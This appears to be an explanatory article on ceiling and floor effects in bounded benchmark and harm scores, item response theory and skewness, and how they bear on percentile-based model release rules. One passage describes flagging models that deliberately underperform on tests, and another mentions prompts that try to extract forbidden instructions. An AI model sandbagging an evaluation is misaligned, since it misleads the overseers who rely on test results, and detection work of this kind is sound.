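# Ceiling and floor effects in benchmark scores and their effect on threshold decisions

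## Scores, latent quantities and the kinds of ceiling and floor

A ceiling effect occurs when test scores bunch near the highest possible value and no longer change with what the test is meant to measure. A floor effect is the same thing at the lowest value. Psychologists and health researchers know both mainly from questionnaires and examinations. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers often decide what to do with a model by comparing a score with a fixed threshold. Most of those scores have a maximum and a minimum, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or a classifier's rating of how harmful an answer is.

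If two language models score 98% and 99% on the same test, the scores alone are not enough to tell how far apart the models are. The difference is one point, but the second model makes half as many mistakes, and on the scale that test theorists most often use, the gap is as wide as the gap between 50% and 67%. If the test has only 100 questions, however, the difference is a single answer and may vanish when someone runs the test again. And if 2% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knew every answer would score 98%, so the second model must have gained its extra point by reproducing errors in the key.

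### From latent quantity to score

The latent quantity, written θ, is the unbounded property underlying the score, such as a model's ability at arithmetic or the harmfulness of an answer. Nobody observes it directly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability narrowly, as performance within one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) under one evaluation protocol, not as general intelligence.

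The score function g turns the latent quantity θ into the observed score, S = g(θ). For a single pass-or-fail question, g is usually the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and flattens at both ends. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. It gives the probability of passing as σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The difficulty b is the ability θ at which a language model has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b.

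Under this formula, if every question has the same difficulty b and a = 1, a score of 98% corresponds to an ability about 3.9 units above b, and 99% to about 4.6. In the middle of the curve, the same 0.7-unit increase raises a score from 50% to 67%. An easy question also contributes little to the estimate of ability. A question's statistical information about θ is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. This is 0.25a² when P is 50% and 0.0099a² when P is 99%, so it takes about 25 questions at 99% to estimate a model's ability as precisely as one question at 50%.

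A real test averages many such curves, and its behaviour near the top depends on how many hard questions it contains. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) argues that weighting questions by difficulty could delay benchmark saturation, which occurs when a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) shows that accuracy compresses differences in ability at both ends of the scale. Weak models with accuracies between 10% and 15% had abilities from about −3 to −1, and strong models with nearly equal accuracies had abilities from 1.5 to 2.5. Between 23% and 31% of the models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. These shifts do not prove that the ability ranking is better, because each ability estimate near a limit rests on few informative questions.

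The units also call for some caution. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that adding a constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, as does rescaling them all together with the discriminations. The logistic shape is also an assumption, and another curve would give a gap other than 0.7. The choice of curve does not affect the order of the models, or the general fact that equal steps in θ eventually produce smaller and smaller steps in the score wherever a smooth curve levels off towards a limit.

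A distribution is how often each score occurs, and skewness measures how lopsided it is. The scores 70, 95, 98, 99 and 99 have a long tail toward the low end, which makes their skewness negative and pulls their average (92.2) below their middle value (98). In *Floor and ceiling effects*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, Haqiqatkhah (2025) describes negative skewness with small variability as the mark of a ceiling, and positive skewness with small variability as the mark of a floor.

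A quantile is the value at or below which a stated share of the observations lies. If 1,000 harm scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 99th percentile is the 990th score, with ten scores above it if there are no ties. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms in language models, uses this definition and adds the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score in a stated share of the worst cases, which in *SHARP* is the worst 5% of prompts. The exceedance rate instead starts from a fixed limit and gives the share of scores above it. A release rule is a stated condition on such results, such as "Release the model only if the 99th percentile of harm is at most 0.8". A model with 12 of 1,000 scores above 0.8 would fail this rule, because its exceedance rate of 1.2% is more than the 1% allowed.

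### Which tail?

Suppose a laboratory gives 30 models the same 1,000 prompts and samples 20 answers from each model to each prompt. "The tail" can then mean the tail of any of four different distributions.

A model's 1,000 harm values, one for each prompt, form its distribution across prompts. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) plots such a distribution for the toxicity of answers from LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model. Most answers were mild, with a long tail of more toxic ones. The tail was heavier under the original toxicity classifier, which stood in for human raters, than under a fine-tuned version of it, so the choice of grader changes the tail.

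The 20 answers to a single prompt form the distribution across runs. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The paper reports many prompts with a probability above zero but below 1%, including attempts to extract forbidden instructions that the model usually refused.

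This randomness is easy to underestimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and each question is answered once and marked right or wrong. Two-thirds of the variance in the marks then comes from randomness in the answers and one-third from differences between questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that a model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

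The laboratory has 30 average scores, one for each model. Some decision rules use quantiles of this kind of distribution to identify models that are unusual compared with other models. To catch models that deliberately underperform on a test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any test run whose pattern of answers fell below a plausibility threshold set at the 10th percentile of 171 models. Such a rule doesn't measure how bad a model's worst answers are.

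The last distribution is the sampling distribution of an average score, which is the set of averages the laboratory would get if it repeatedly drew a fresh set of 1,000 prompts. The laboratory observes only one of these averages and uses statistical theory to estimate how much they would vary. For pass-or-fail questions drawn independently, Miller gives the standard error, the typical distance between the observed average and the true one, as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n the number of questions. At 98% on 1,000 questions, that is 0.44 percentage points. The standard error shrinks towards zero as the laboratory adds prompts, but the spread across prompts does not. A model can therefore have a very low average harm, measured very precisely, and still cause severe harm at the 99th percentile.

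A rule on the 99th percentile of harm uses one model's distribution of harm across prompts. Jones and colleagues look at the upper tail because much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities. The 99th percentile indicates what to expect in about 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile what to expect in about 10,000.

Repeated runs still matter to the rule, because the laboratory has to decide what number to assign to each prompt. For example, model A might have a 0.5% chance of giving a harmful answer on each of the 1,000 prompts, while model B always gives a harmful answer on five of them and never on the rest. With one answer per prompt, each model produces about five harmful answers, so the count doesn't distinguish them. If each prompt is scored by its elicitation probability, A looks worse at the 99th percentile, where its value is 0.5% and B's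 is zero, but B looks worse at the 99.9th, where the values are 0.5% and 100%. A rule that sets a percentile is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how many answers each prompt's value is based on.

The estimated percentile also has a wide sampling distribution, since only ten of the 1,000 prompts lie above it. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) deals with this by comparing the limit with a high-probability upper bound on the risk measure, so that an estimate that is low by chance is less likely to pass.

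### How a score runs out

The limits on a score come from different places, and they lose different things.

*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) takes the first distinction from measurement theory. An "essential maximum" is a value that stays the same when anything is added to it, and that no combination of smaller values reaches. The paper's example is the speed of light, since two speeds below it always combine into another speed below it. The logistic curve behaves this way, so scores saturate smoothly. One extra unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, a score of 90% to 96%, and a score of 99% to 99.6%. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so a long enough test could in principle still detect it.

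Under a "Tobit maximum", named after a regression model for such data, two values below the cap can add up to the cap. This is clipping, in which the instrument records every value beyond the cap as the cap itself. Haqiqatkhah gives the example of a sleep questionnaire whose top category is "12 hours or more", where thirteen and seventeen hours produce the same entry even if the question is repeated. On a harm scale that stops at 5, a dangerous answer and a far more dangerous one likewise both score 5. If 30 of 1,000 answers receive exactly 5, the distribution has an atom at the top score, meaning a single value with a positive share of all observations, here 3%. Truncation instead discards the values beyond the limit, and Šimkovic and Träuble show that it does not by itself produce a ceiling effect in their sense.

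Multiple-choice tests have a floor above zero. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, observe that accuracy nominally runs from 0% to 100%, but random guessing gets 50% on a test with two equally common answers. This floor can vary within one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) analyses a set of reasoning tasks with 2 to 19 options, so the floor ranges from 50% down to about 5%. On a four-option test, a model that knows some answers and guesses at random on the rest needs to know only one answer in fifteen to score 30%. Land and Bikel note that scores can also fall below chance when models pick a tempting wrong option.

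Land and Bikel use a single formula to model both the chance floor and the opposite defect, a ceiling below 100%. The probability that a model's answer matches the key is c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where c is the lower limit for that question and d the upper. For a sound question, d is close to 1, because a strong enough model always matches the key. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often and d drops. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they then tested whether an upper limit of 0 or 1 explained the answers better. A language model that weighed the opinions of several others judged 95% of the 200 most suspect questions to be mislabelled. A low d can also mean that the question is ambiguous or too hard for every model in the group.

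If 2% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model can score 99% only by agreeing with at least half of those wrong answers, so a higher score is a bad sign above 98%. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to rate answers) that agreed with the detected errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether test material had leaked into its training or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

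The number of questions also limits how finely scores can distinguish models. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems, so its scores move in steps of 0.6 percentage points and no model can score exactly 98% or 99%. On a test of 40 questions, a model with a true pass rate of 98% gets every question right 45% of the time, rising to 67% for a model with a true rate of 99%. A short test therefore produces a cluster of perfect scores even when the true pass rate approaches its maximum gradually as ability increases.

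Adding questions makes a small gap between two models easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. With 1,000 independent questions, the gap between 98% and 99% is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the conventional 1.96. With 5,000, it is about four times. Comparing both models' answers to the same questions, one question at a time, usually makes the result more precise. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, make it less precise. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. A question is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, so the gap that a short test can detect also depends on the model's ability. For this reason, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the smallest detectable gap separately for each ability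 level when they used a 40-question test to check whether a model had changed.

### The 15% rule

A scale is usually said to have a ceiling or floor effect if more than 15% of respondents get the highest or lowest possible score, respectively. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients in Japan, applies this rule. Health researchers commonly trace it to *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), whose criteria came from existing guidelines and from consensus within the research group. The 15% figure doesn't come from a calculation, and other studies use different limits. *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* uses 10% and notes that no threshold is universal. *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire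 accepts anything below 30%, and *The Swedish RAND-36* allows 50% for single questions and 15% for whole scales.

A bigger problem than the cut-off is that the rule counts only scores at the exact extreme, and a scale can lose its sensitivity well before that. In *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* of a questionnaire on anti-clotting treatment, 10.3% of patients had the maximum of 75 points, so the full scale passed the rule. But 43.1% scored above 69, too close to the maximum for any later improvement in an individual patient to be distinguished from measurement error.

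This gap is even wider for AI benchmarks. A model with a true pass rate of 99% will almost never answer all 5,000 of 5,000 questions correctly, so a table in which every leading model scores between 97% and 99.5% has no model at the maximum and passes the check. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, scores bunch around 98%, which the rule does not check. When applied to harm scores across prompts, the rule can make the opposite error and flag a floor effect that doesn't matter for release, because ordinary requests can put far more than 15% of the scores at zero while the release decision depends on the highest scores.

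Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, sensibly adapted the rule when they built a reasoning test to compare GPT-3 models with people. They used chance level instead of zero as the worst score, and checked each question type as well as the full test. Among their 61 human participants, the full test showed no ceiling or floor, but three of its 16 question types had a ceiling and one had a floor, so checking only the total score can miss ceilings and floors in the parts.

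Even a correct count does not show whether a limit has spoiled a particular comparison. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 experiment in which people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and the original researcher attributed this to a ceiling effect, because large shares of both groups had given the maximum rating. Other researchers removed the extreme ratings or fitted a Tobit model, and still found no significant effect. One of them estimated by simulation that the replication still had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect despite the ceiling. On this evidence, the bunching of ratings at the maximum probably does not explain why the replication found no difference.

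Haqiqatkhah proposes a fuller check that uses the mean, variance and skewness of each respondent's scores. Under a ceiling, respondents with higher means have smaller variances and more negative skewness. Under a floor, those with lower means have smaller variances and more positive skewness. The check detects scores bunched near a limit as well as at it, but it needs many scores from each respondent.

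### Test ceiling or mastery

A perfect score can mean that the test has no harder questions or that the task itself gets no harder. Haqiqatkhah likewise distinguishes limits of the instrument from limits of the process being measured. Nobody can drink less than zero alcohol in a day, so a large number of zeros in a drinking diary may be accurate. Zeros on a depression scale are harder to interpret, because people who score zero could differ in how happy they are. That difference counts as hidden variation only if happiness and depression are one latent quantity. Anyone interpreting a harm score of zero has to make the same choice about what is being measured. If harm itself stops at zero, the floor conceals no variation, but if θ is meant to include how far a model is from giving a harmful answer, two models that score zero may differ a good deal.

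For a capability test, the practical way to distinguish a ceiling from mastery is to write harder questions of the same kind. If the models' scores spread out again, the old test had a ceiling. If all the models still pass, mastery becomes the better explanation, at least for the domain those questions cover. A high score can also come from accidental regularities in the test data. Ott and colleagues cite analyses of language benchmarks on which systems scored above human level, often by recognising such regularities, which did not carry over to other data. Testing the models on new questions from a different source can check for this.

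How much a test ceiling matters depends on where the decision threshold sits. *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population* describes a survey instrument validated in seventeen countries. The instrument has a strong ceiling, with the 75th percentile at or near the maximum of 100 in most of the countries, but it still identifies people with low health literacy because they score toward the bottom of the scale. Questions that every model gets right can also remain useful. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, 8% of their set, because all the generative models gave the same answer, and many of these were clear-cut safety cases. Such questions don't help rank the models, but a developer has good reason to keep them to check whether a new model still handles the clear cases as the others do.

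## How a bound turns a symmetric latent distribution into a skewed score distribution

On the logistic curve, scores of 98% and 99% are 0.70 units of θ apart, while scores of 50% and 51% are only about 0.04 apart. The first gap is nearly eighteen times as large because the curve is flatter near the ceiling. With a discrimination of 1, its slope at a score of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.02 at 98% and 0.01 at 99%.

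The factor of eighteen is specific to the logistic curve. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of mental tests, compares the logistic curve with the older normal ogive, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. With suitable scaling, the two always differ by less than one percentage point, so it would take a lot of test data to show which fits better. But on the normal ogive, the step from 98% to 99% is only 0.46 in the same units, about eleven times the step from 50% to 51%.

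The uneven slope also changes the shape of a distribution. Suppose the values of θ lie symmetrically around a point near the floor. The curve is steeper above that point than below it, so moving one unit up from the centre raises the score by more than moving one unit down lowers it. The upper half of the score distribution is therefore more spread out than the lower half, which gives the scores positive skewness. Near the ceiling, the curve is steeper below the centre than above it, so the skewness is negative.

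### An approximation for narrow spreads

How much skewness this produces depends on how curved the score function is across the range where θ varies. Let θ be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that θ = μ + σZ, where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If σ is small, a parabola (the second-order Taylor expansion) can stand in for the score function g near μ:

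S ≈ g(μ) + σg′(μ)Z + ½σ²g″(μ)Z²

Here g′ is the slope and g″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Write k for σg′(μ) and m for ½σ²g″(μ). Since Z² averages 1, the distance of a score from the mean score is about kZ + m(Z² − 1). Skewness is the average cube of that distance, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The average cube works out at 6k²m + 8m³ and the variance at k² + 2m². When σ is small, m is much smaller than k, and only the first term of each matters:

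skewness ≈ 6k²m / k³ = 6m/k = 3σ · g″(μ)/g′(μ)

For the logistic curve, g′ = p(1 − p) and g″ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p = g(μ) is the median score. The formula then simplifies to

skewness ≈ 3σ(1 − 2p)

If the discrimination a is not 1, aσ replaces σ. The result is zero when the median score is 50%, positive when the median is lower and negative when it is higher.

The table compares the formula with values from numerical integration, for a median score of 0.10.

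| Standard deviation of θ | Skewness from the formula | Actual skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 1.44 |

The formula is good enough for most purposes up to a standard deviation of about 0.5. At 1 it overstates the skewness by 40%, and at 2 it gives more than three times the actual value. The actual skewness is already falling by then, because such a wide spread pushes many scores towards the opposite limit, where the curve flattens again.

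The formula can also underestimate the skewness. With σ = 1 it never exceeds 3. But far below a score of 50% the logistic curve is almost exponential, so the scores are almost log-normal, and a log-normal distribution with σ = 1 has a skewness of 6.2. For a harm score whose values are nearly all very close to zero, the formula can therefore give less than half of the actual skewness, so it is more reliable for the direction of the skew than for its size.

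### Example A: a harm score between 0 and 1

Suppose a classifier scores one answer to each of a very large number of prompts from 0 to 1, where 1 is most harmful. The latent harmfulness θ is normally distributed across prompts, with mean −2.2 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the logistic function of θ.

The function g is increasing, so it keeps values in order and maps each percentile of θ to the same percentile of the score. The median score is g(−2.2), or 0.10. The 99th percentile of θ is 0.13, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and it maps to a score of 0.53. The 1st percentile of θ is −4.53, the same distance below the mean, and it maps to a score of 0.01. The 99th percentile score is therefore 0.43 above the median score, while the 1st percentile score is only 0.09 below it.

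The mean doesn't carry over in this way. The long upper tail raises it to about 0.134, compared with a score of 0.10 at the mean of θ. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.112 and their skewness about +1.7. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 12% of scores below zero, the lowest possible score.

A capability test near its ceiling gives the mirror image of this distribution. If many models take a long test of equally hard questions, and their abilities are normally distributed with a mean 2.2 units above the questions' difficulty, the median accuracy is 90% and the mean is 86.6%. The standard deviation is 11.2 percentage points, as before, and the skewness is −1.7. The long tail is now at the low end, with the 1st percentile at 47% and the 99th at 98.9%. A release rule based on the 99th percentile therefore uses the long tail of a harm score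 but the short tail of an accuracy score.

### Example B: a severity score with a cap

Suppose instead that scores are clipped. The latent severity θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and graders record θ exactly up to 1 and anything higher as 1. The scale has no lower limit. Then 15.9% of the scores are exactly 1. The median stays at 0, but the mean falls to about −0.083 because clipping lowers only the high values. The standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.867, and the skewness falls from 0 to about −0.58.

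The formula for narrow spreads would give a skewness of zero here, because the score function is a straight line below the cap and so g″(μ) = 0. All of the skewness comes from the corner at 1, which a parabola fitted around μ misses. Its size depends on what share of the values lies beyond the cap. The skewness would be only −0.12 if the cap were at 2, with 2.3% of the scores on it, and −1.64 if half of the scores were on the cap.

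In both examples a higher score means more harm and the latent distribution is symmetric, but the skews have opposite signs. In A most answers lie near the floor, where the curve compresses the differences between mild answers. In B the cap removes the differences between the worst answers. A bounded scale therefore does not always give harm scores a long upper tail.

The direction in B does not depend on θ being normally distributed. Eberl and Klar, in *On the Skewness Order of van Zwet and Oja*, restate van Zwet's 1964 theorem that a non-decreasing function whose slope never falls (a convex function) cannot reduce the skewness of a variable. The theorem also implies that a non-decreasing function whose slope never rises, such as a cap at the top, can only lower the skewness or leave it unchanged. If a capped severity score has a skewness of +1, the uncapped values on that scale must therefore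 have a skewness of at least +1.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover example A, because the slope of the logistic curve rises only up to a score of 50% and falls after that. About 98.6% of the answers in A lie below that point, so the result still goes in the expected direction.

The amount of skew also depends on how it is measured. Besides the measure based on cubed deviations from the mean, Eberl and Klar discuss Bowley's coefficient, which compares how far the upper and lower quartiles lie from the median. It is +0.26 in example A but exactly zero in example B, where both quartiles lie below the cap and clipping does not move them. An analyst who looked only at the quartiles in example B would see no sign that 15.9% of the answers had hit the maximum.

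### Evidence from school tests

Educational tests can help show how far this mechanism explains real scores, because very large groups take tests of different difficulty. Lord (1954), in *A Survey of Actual Test-Score Distributions With Respect to Skewness and Kurtosis*, compared 48 aptitude and achievement tests. The easier tests tended to have negatively skewed scores and the harder ones positively skewed scores, as expected from the logistic curve. But different populations took the tests, so some of the difference in skew could have come from the test takers.

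Ho and Yu, in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, examined 504 score distributions from 14 state testing programmes in the United States, covering reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 in 2010 and 2011. Of these, 174 were distributions of raw scores, the number of questions answered correctly. All 174 tests were easy for the pupils, who averaged at least 55% correct on each, and all the raw score distributions were negatively skewed.

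The other 330 were scale scores, which the programmes derived from the answers with item response theory. Ho and Yu explain that some of the conversions work much like the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the logistic curve and so stretches both ends of the scale. In the eight programmes that published both kinds of score, median skewness was between −0.85 and −0.43 for raw scores and between −0.13 and +0.22 for scale scores. In Idaho, all 24 raw-score distributions had negative skewness and all 24 scale-score distributions had positive skewness for the same tests and years, so the sign of the skewness depended on the scoring.

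Scale scores may not show the true shape of pupils' ability. In New York, the median skewness of the scale scores was +0.66 in 2010 and −0.87 in 2011, and the pupils are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Ho and Yu do not try to explain each state's figures, but they describe several ways scoring can produce such results. For example, the logit of 100% is infinite, so a programme has to choose the highest scale score by judgement or extrapolation. If many pupils have perfect marks, this choice can change the skewness considerably.

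The limited number of questions also adds skewness. Ho and Yu give the textbook formula for the simplest case, in which every test-taker has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly. The skewness of the scores is then (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)). For models with a true pass rate of 98%, that is −0.69 on a test of 100 questions and −0.22 on a test of 1,000, even though the models have equal ability. This skewness has the same sign as the skewness from the curve, but it shrinks as the test gets longer, while the skewness from the curve remains.

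#### Skewness without a ceiling, and a ceiling without skewness

Ho and Yu think it is a mistake to use negative skewness as an index of a ceiling effect, as people often do. They define a ceiling effect as too little measurement precision to tell apart the people at the top, and argue that skewness is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

Skewness alone isn't sufficient evidence of a floor or ceiling effect. If each estimate in a symmetric set of ability estimates is replaced with its exponential, the low values lie close together and the distribution has positive skewness, which looks like a floor effect. But the measurement errors at the low end shrink along with the distances, so any two models are as easy to tell apart as before. An overly easy test does make models harder to tell apart, because questions that nearly every model gets right provide little information about ability.

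Skewness is not necessary for a ceiling effect either. Ho and Yu found 46 scale-score distributions that were almost symmetric, with skewness within 0.1 of zero and tails close to those of a normal distribution. They show six of these in which only a few widely spaced scores cover the top of the range. Pupils crowded at the top would have made the skewness negative, but the wide spacing of the top scores cancelled this out. In some New York and Texas distributions, more than 10% of pupils had the highest score, so gifted programmes that admit pupils from the 90th and 96th percentiles would have had the same cut-off.

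An AI leaderboard converted to a logit scale can therefore look symmetric even if the test barely separates the best models. The number of distinct scores among the top tenth of models, which Ho and Yu report for pupils, would show the problem more directly.

### Is the latent quantity symmetric?

Examples A and B both began with a normal θ, which is symmetric. In practice, this symmetry is an assumption, and it is hard to test because the scale of θ is partly a matter of convention.

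Šimkovic and Träuble explain that fixing a scale takes an operation like laying two rods end to end, where a useful scale gives the pair the sum of the two lengths. Social scientists often have trouble finding and justifying such an operation. There is no obvious one for combining two abilities or two harmful answers. If only the order of the values has meaning, any strictly increasing function of θ is as good a scale as θ itself.

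*Some Latent Trait Models* transforms the scale of the Rasch model, a version of the logistic model in which every question has the same discrimination. It replaces each ability θ with θ* = e^θ and each difficulty b with b* = e^b. The chance of a correct answer is then θ*/(θ* + b*), which is the same number as before, so no set of answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. But if θ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, θ* has a skewness of 6.2.

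On the θ* scale, the latent harmfulness in example A has a skewness of 6.2 and the scores have a skewness of 1.7, so the score function reduces skewness instead of creating it. The θ and θ* descriptions fit the same answers equally well. The claim that the floor made the scores skewed is true only on a scale where latent harmfulness is symmetric.

The freedom to choose a scale has limits. *Some Latent Trait Models* points out that for a single question, any increasing curve can serve as the definition of ability. Once that question has fixed the scale, the shapes of all the other questions' curves can be tested against data. If they are also logistic, that finding is a good reason to use the logistic scale, but it doesn't show how ability is distributed in a particular group. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) rescales the scores until the curves of all the questions are normal ogives,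 and gives up the theory if no rescaling achieves this. Lord then separately assumes that ability is normally distributed in the group, because this simplifies many of the results.

Lord was later willing to change the scale for other reasons. In *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, Lord (1974) reports that harder questions tended to have higher discrimination in six sets of test data, and that a suitable transformation of the ability scale could remove this correlation. Only a non-linear transformation can do that, and it will usually also change the skewness of the abilities.

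Skewed scores do not by themselves prove a bound effect. Ho and Yu use a standard procedure that replaces each score with the normal value at the same percentile rank, which turns almost any smooth distribution into a normal one. Any smooth set of skewed scores is therefore just as compatible with a normal latent quantity and some increasing score function as with a skewed latent quantity and a linear score function.

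The choice of scale can affect practical conclusions too. When Ho and Yu normalised the scores of pupils in one large eastern state, the correlation between third-grade and fourth-grade scores rose from 0.64 to 0.75. A tenth of the schools moved by more than 13 percentile places in a simple ranking by their pupils' progress over those grades. Ho and Yu call these comparisons illustrative, since a careful analyst would have looked at the data first and perhaps chosen another model.

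The latent quantity may also be skewed itself. Haqiqatkhah gives the example of smoking, where one mechanism may determine whether the behaviour occurs at all and another how strong it is. A set of test prompts can have a similar structure. Suppose 95% of the prompts are ordinary requests, with a mean θ of −3, and 5% are deliberate attacks, with a mean of +1, and that θ is normal within each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined distribution of θ has a skewness of +2.7 even before θ is converted to a bounded score. Its standard deviation is about 1, the same as in example A, so a developer who knew only the mean and standard deviation of θ could easily mistake one distribution for the other. This mixture seems a more realistic starting point for a harm evaluation than a single normal distribution, so developers should allow for a skewed θ when they interpret measurements of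 rare harmful behaviour.

An evaluator can find out how much of a skew comes from the test by giving the same group a different test. Lord's 1952 monograph observes that two tests of the same ability, given to the same people, may produce one positively and one negatively skewed distribution. Someone who saw only one of the distributions might conclude that most of the group were incompetent, or that most were very competent, depending on the test. Whatever scale is used for θ, its distribution in a fixed group can't be skewed both ways, so at least one of the tests must have affected the skew of its scores. But if a group of models has negatively skewed accuracies on both an easy test and a harder one with a median near 50%, the easy test's ceiling is not enough to explain the skew.

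An atom is less ambiguous than skewness because a strictly increasing transformation cannot create or break ties. If 3% of the answers have exactly the top severity score, they will still be tied after any such transformation. Rating those answers again on a scale with more categories at the top would show whether the cap was hiding real differences, just as harder questions do for a capability test.

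## When the skew changes a decision based on a tail quantile

Skew in the scores does not by itself make a release rule give the wrong decision. In example A, the harm scores have a skewness of +1.7 and a 99th percentile of 0.53, so the model fails a rule that requires the 99th percentile to be at most 0.45. On the curve that relates scores to θ, a score of 0.45 corresponds to a θ of −0.20. The 99th percentile of θ is 0.13, which is above that limit, so the model would also fail if the developer could observe θ directly.

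The verdicts agree because the score function g is increasing and so keeps the answers in order. If Q(p) stands for the quantile at level p, then

Q_S(p) = g(Q_θ(p))

Statisticians call this property equivariance, and it also holds for clipping. With a cap of 1, the 99th percentile of the recorded scores is the smaller of 1 and the 99th percentile of θ.

The rule also doesn't depend on how the scores below t are arranged or how far any higher scores lie above it. "The 99th percentile is at most t" means only that at least 99% of the scores are at most t, which is the same as an exceedance rate of at most 1%.

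A developer can therefore ignore the skew if four conditions hold, any of which can fail: the percentile comes from the sorted scores, the limit lies below any cap, the rule applies to individual scores, and the decision depends only on how often scores exceed the limit.

### Estimating the percentile from a mean and a standard deviation

Someone who has only a mean and a standard deviation, perhaps from a published table, may estimate the 99th percentile as the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, which is correct for a normal distribution. In example A, where the mean is 0.134 and the standard deviation is 0.112, this formula gives 0.395, but the true 99th percentile is 0.53. With a limit of 0.45, the developer would release a model that should be held back, since 2.3% of its answers score above the limit and the rule allows only 1%.

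The error comes from the formula, so testing more prompts would not help, but counting the answers that score above 0.45 would. Among 1,000 prompts, about 23 answers would score above 0.45, and the chance of seeing ten or fewer is only about 0.2%.

For the tail nearest the bound, the error is in the opposite direction. In the mirror image of example A, a group of models has a mean accuracy of 86.6% and a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points. The formula puts the 95th percentile 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at 105%, while the true value is 97.9%. If the developer reviews any group whose 95th percentile is above 98%, the formula triggers an unnecessary review. An accuracy of 105% is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a harm score of 0.395 looks plausible.

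The formula's error depends on the percentile. In example A, the formula is slightly too high at the 84th percentile (0.246 instead of 0.231) and nearly right at the 90th. Beyond that it is increasingly too low, so a check at the 90th percentile would not reveal the error at the 99th.

A mean and a standard deviation don't narrow down the 99th percentile very much. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) gives the most extreme distributions possible when only these two numbers are known, and they imply that the 99th percentile can lie up to 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. In example A that would be 1.25, but scores can't exceed 1, so the 99th percentile can be at most 1. It would reach 1 if 1.1% of the scores were exactly 1 and the rest had a mean of about 0.124 and a standard deviation of about 0.065, which would leave the overall mean and standard deviation the same as in example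 A.

More complex formulas can also fail near a bound. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) gave four open language models 30,000 prompts each and scored the answers with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values beyond a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is positive for a heavy tail with no upper limit, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with a finite upper limit.

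With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. These values imply that scores have no upper limit, but they cannot exceed 1. For Mistral-Nemo, moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, which implies an upper limit. Zhou attributes this change to the concentration of scores near the maximum. Of the Mistral-Nemo answers above the 99th percentile, 14% scored above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95. After a logit transformation, the distribution fitted the scores of all four models at the 99th percentile, with ξ between −0.18 and 0.

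The shape of a tail, like skewness, depends on the choice of scale, so the light tails on the logit scale are no truer than the tails on another scale, although Zhou calls them the true ones. A rule based on the 99th percentile doesn't require an assumption about the tail's shape in this case, because 300 of the 30,000 scores lie above that percentile and the developer can read it from the sorted list.

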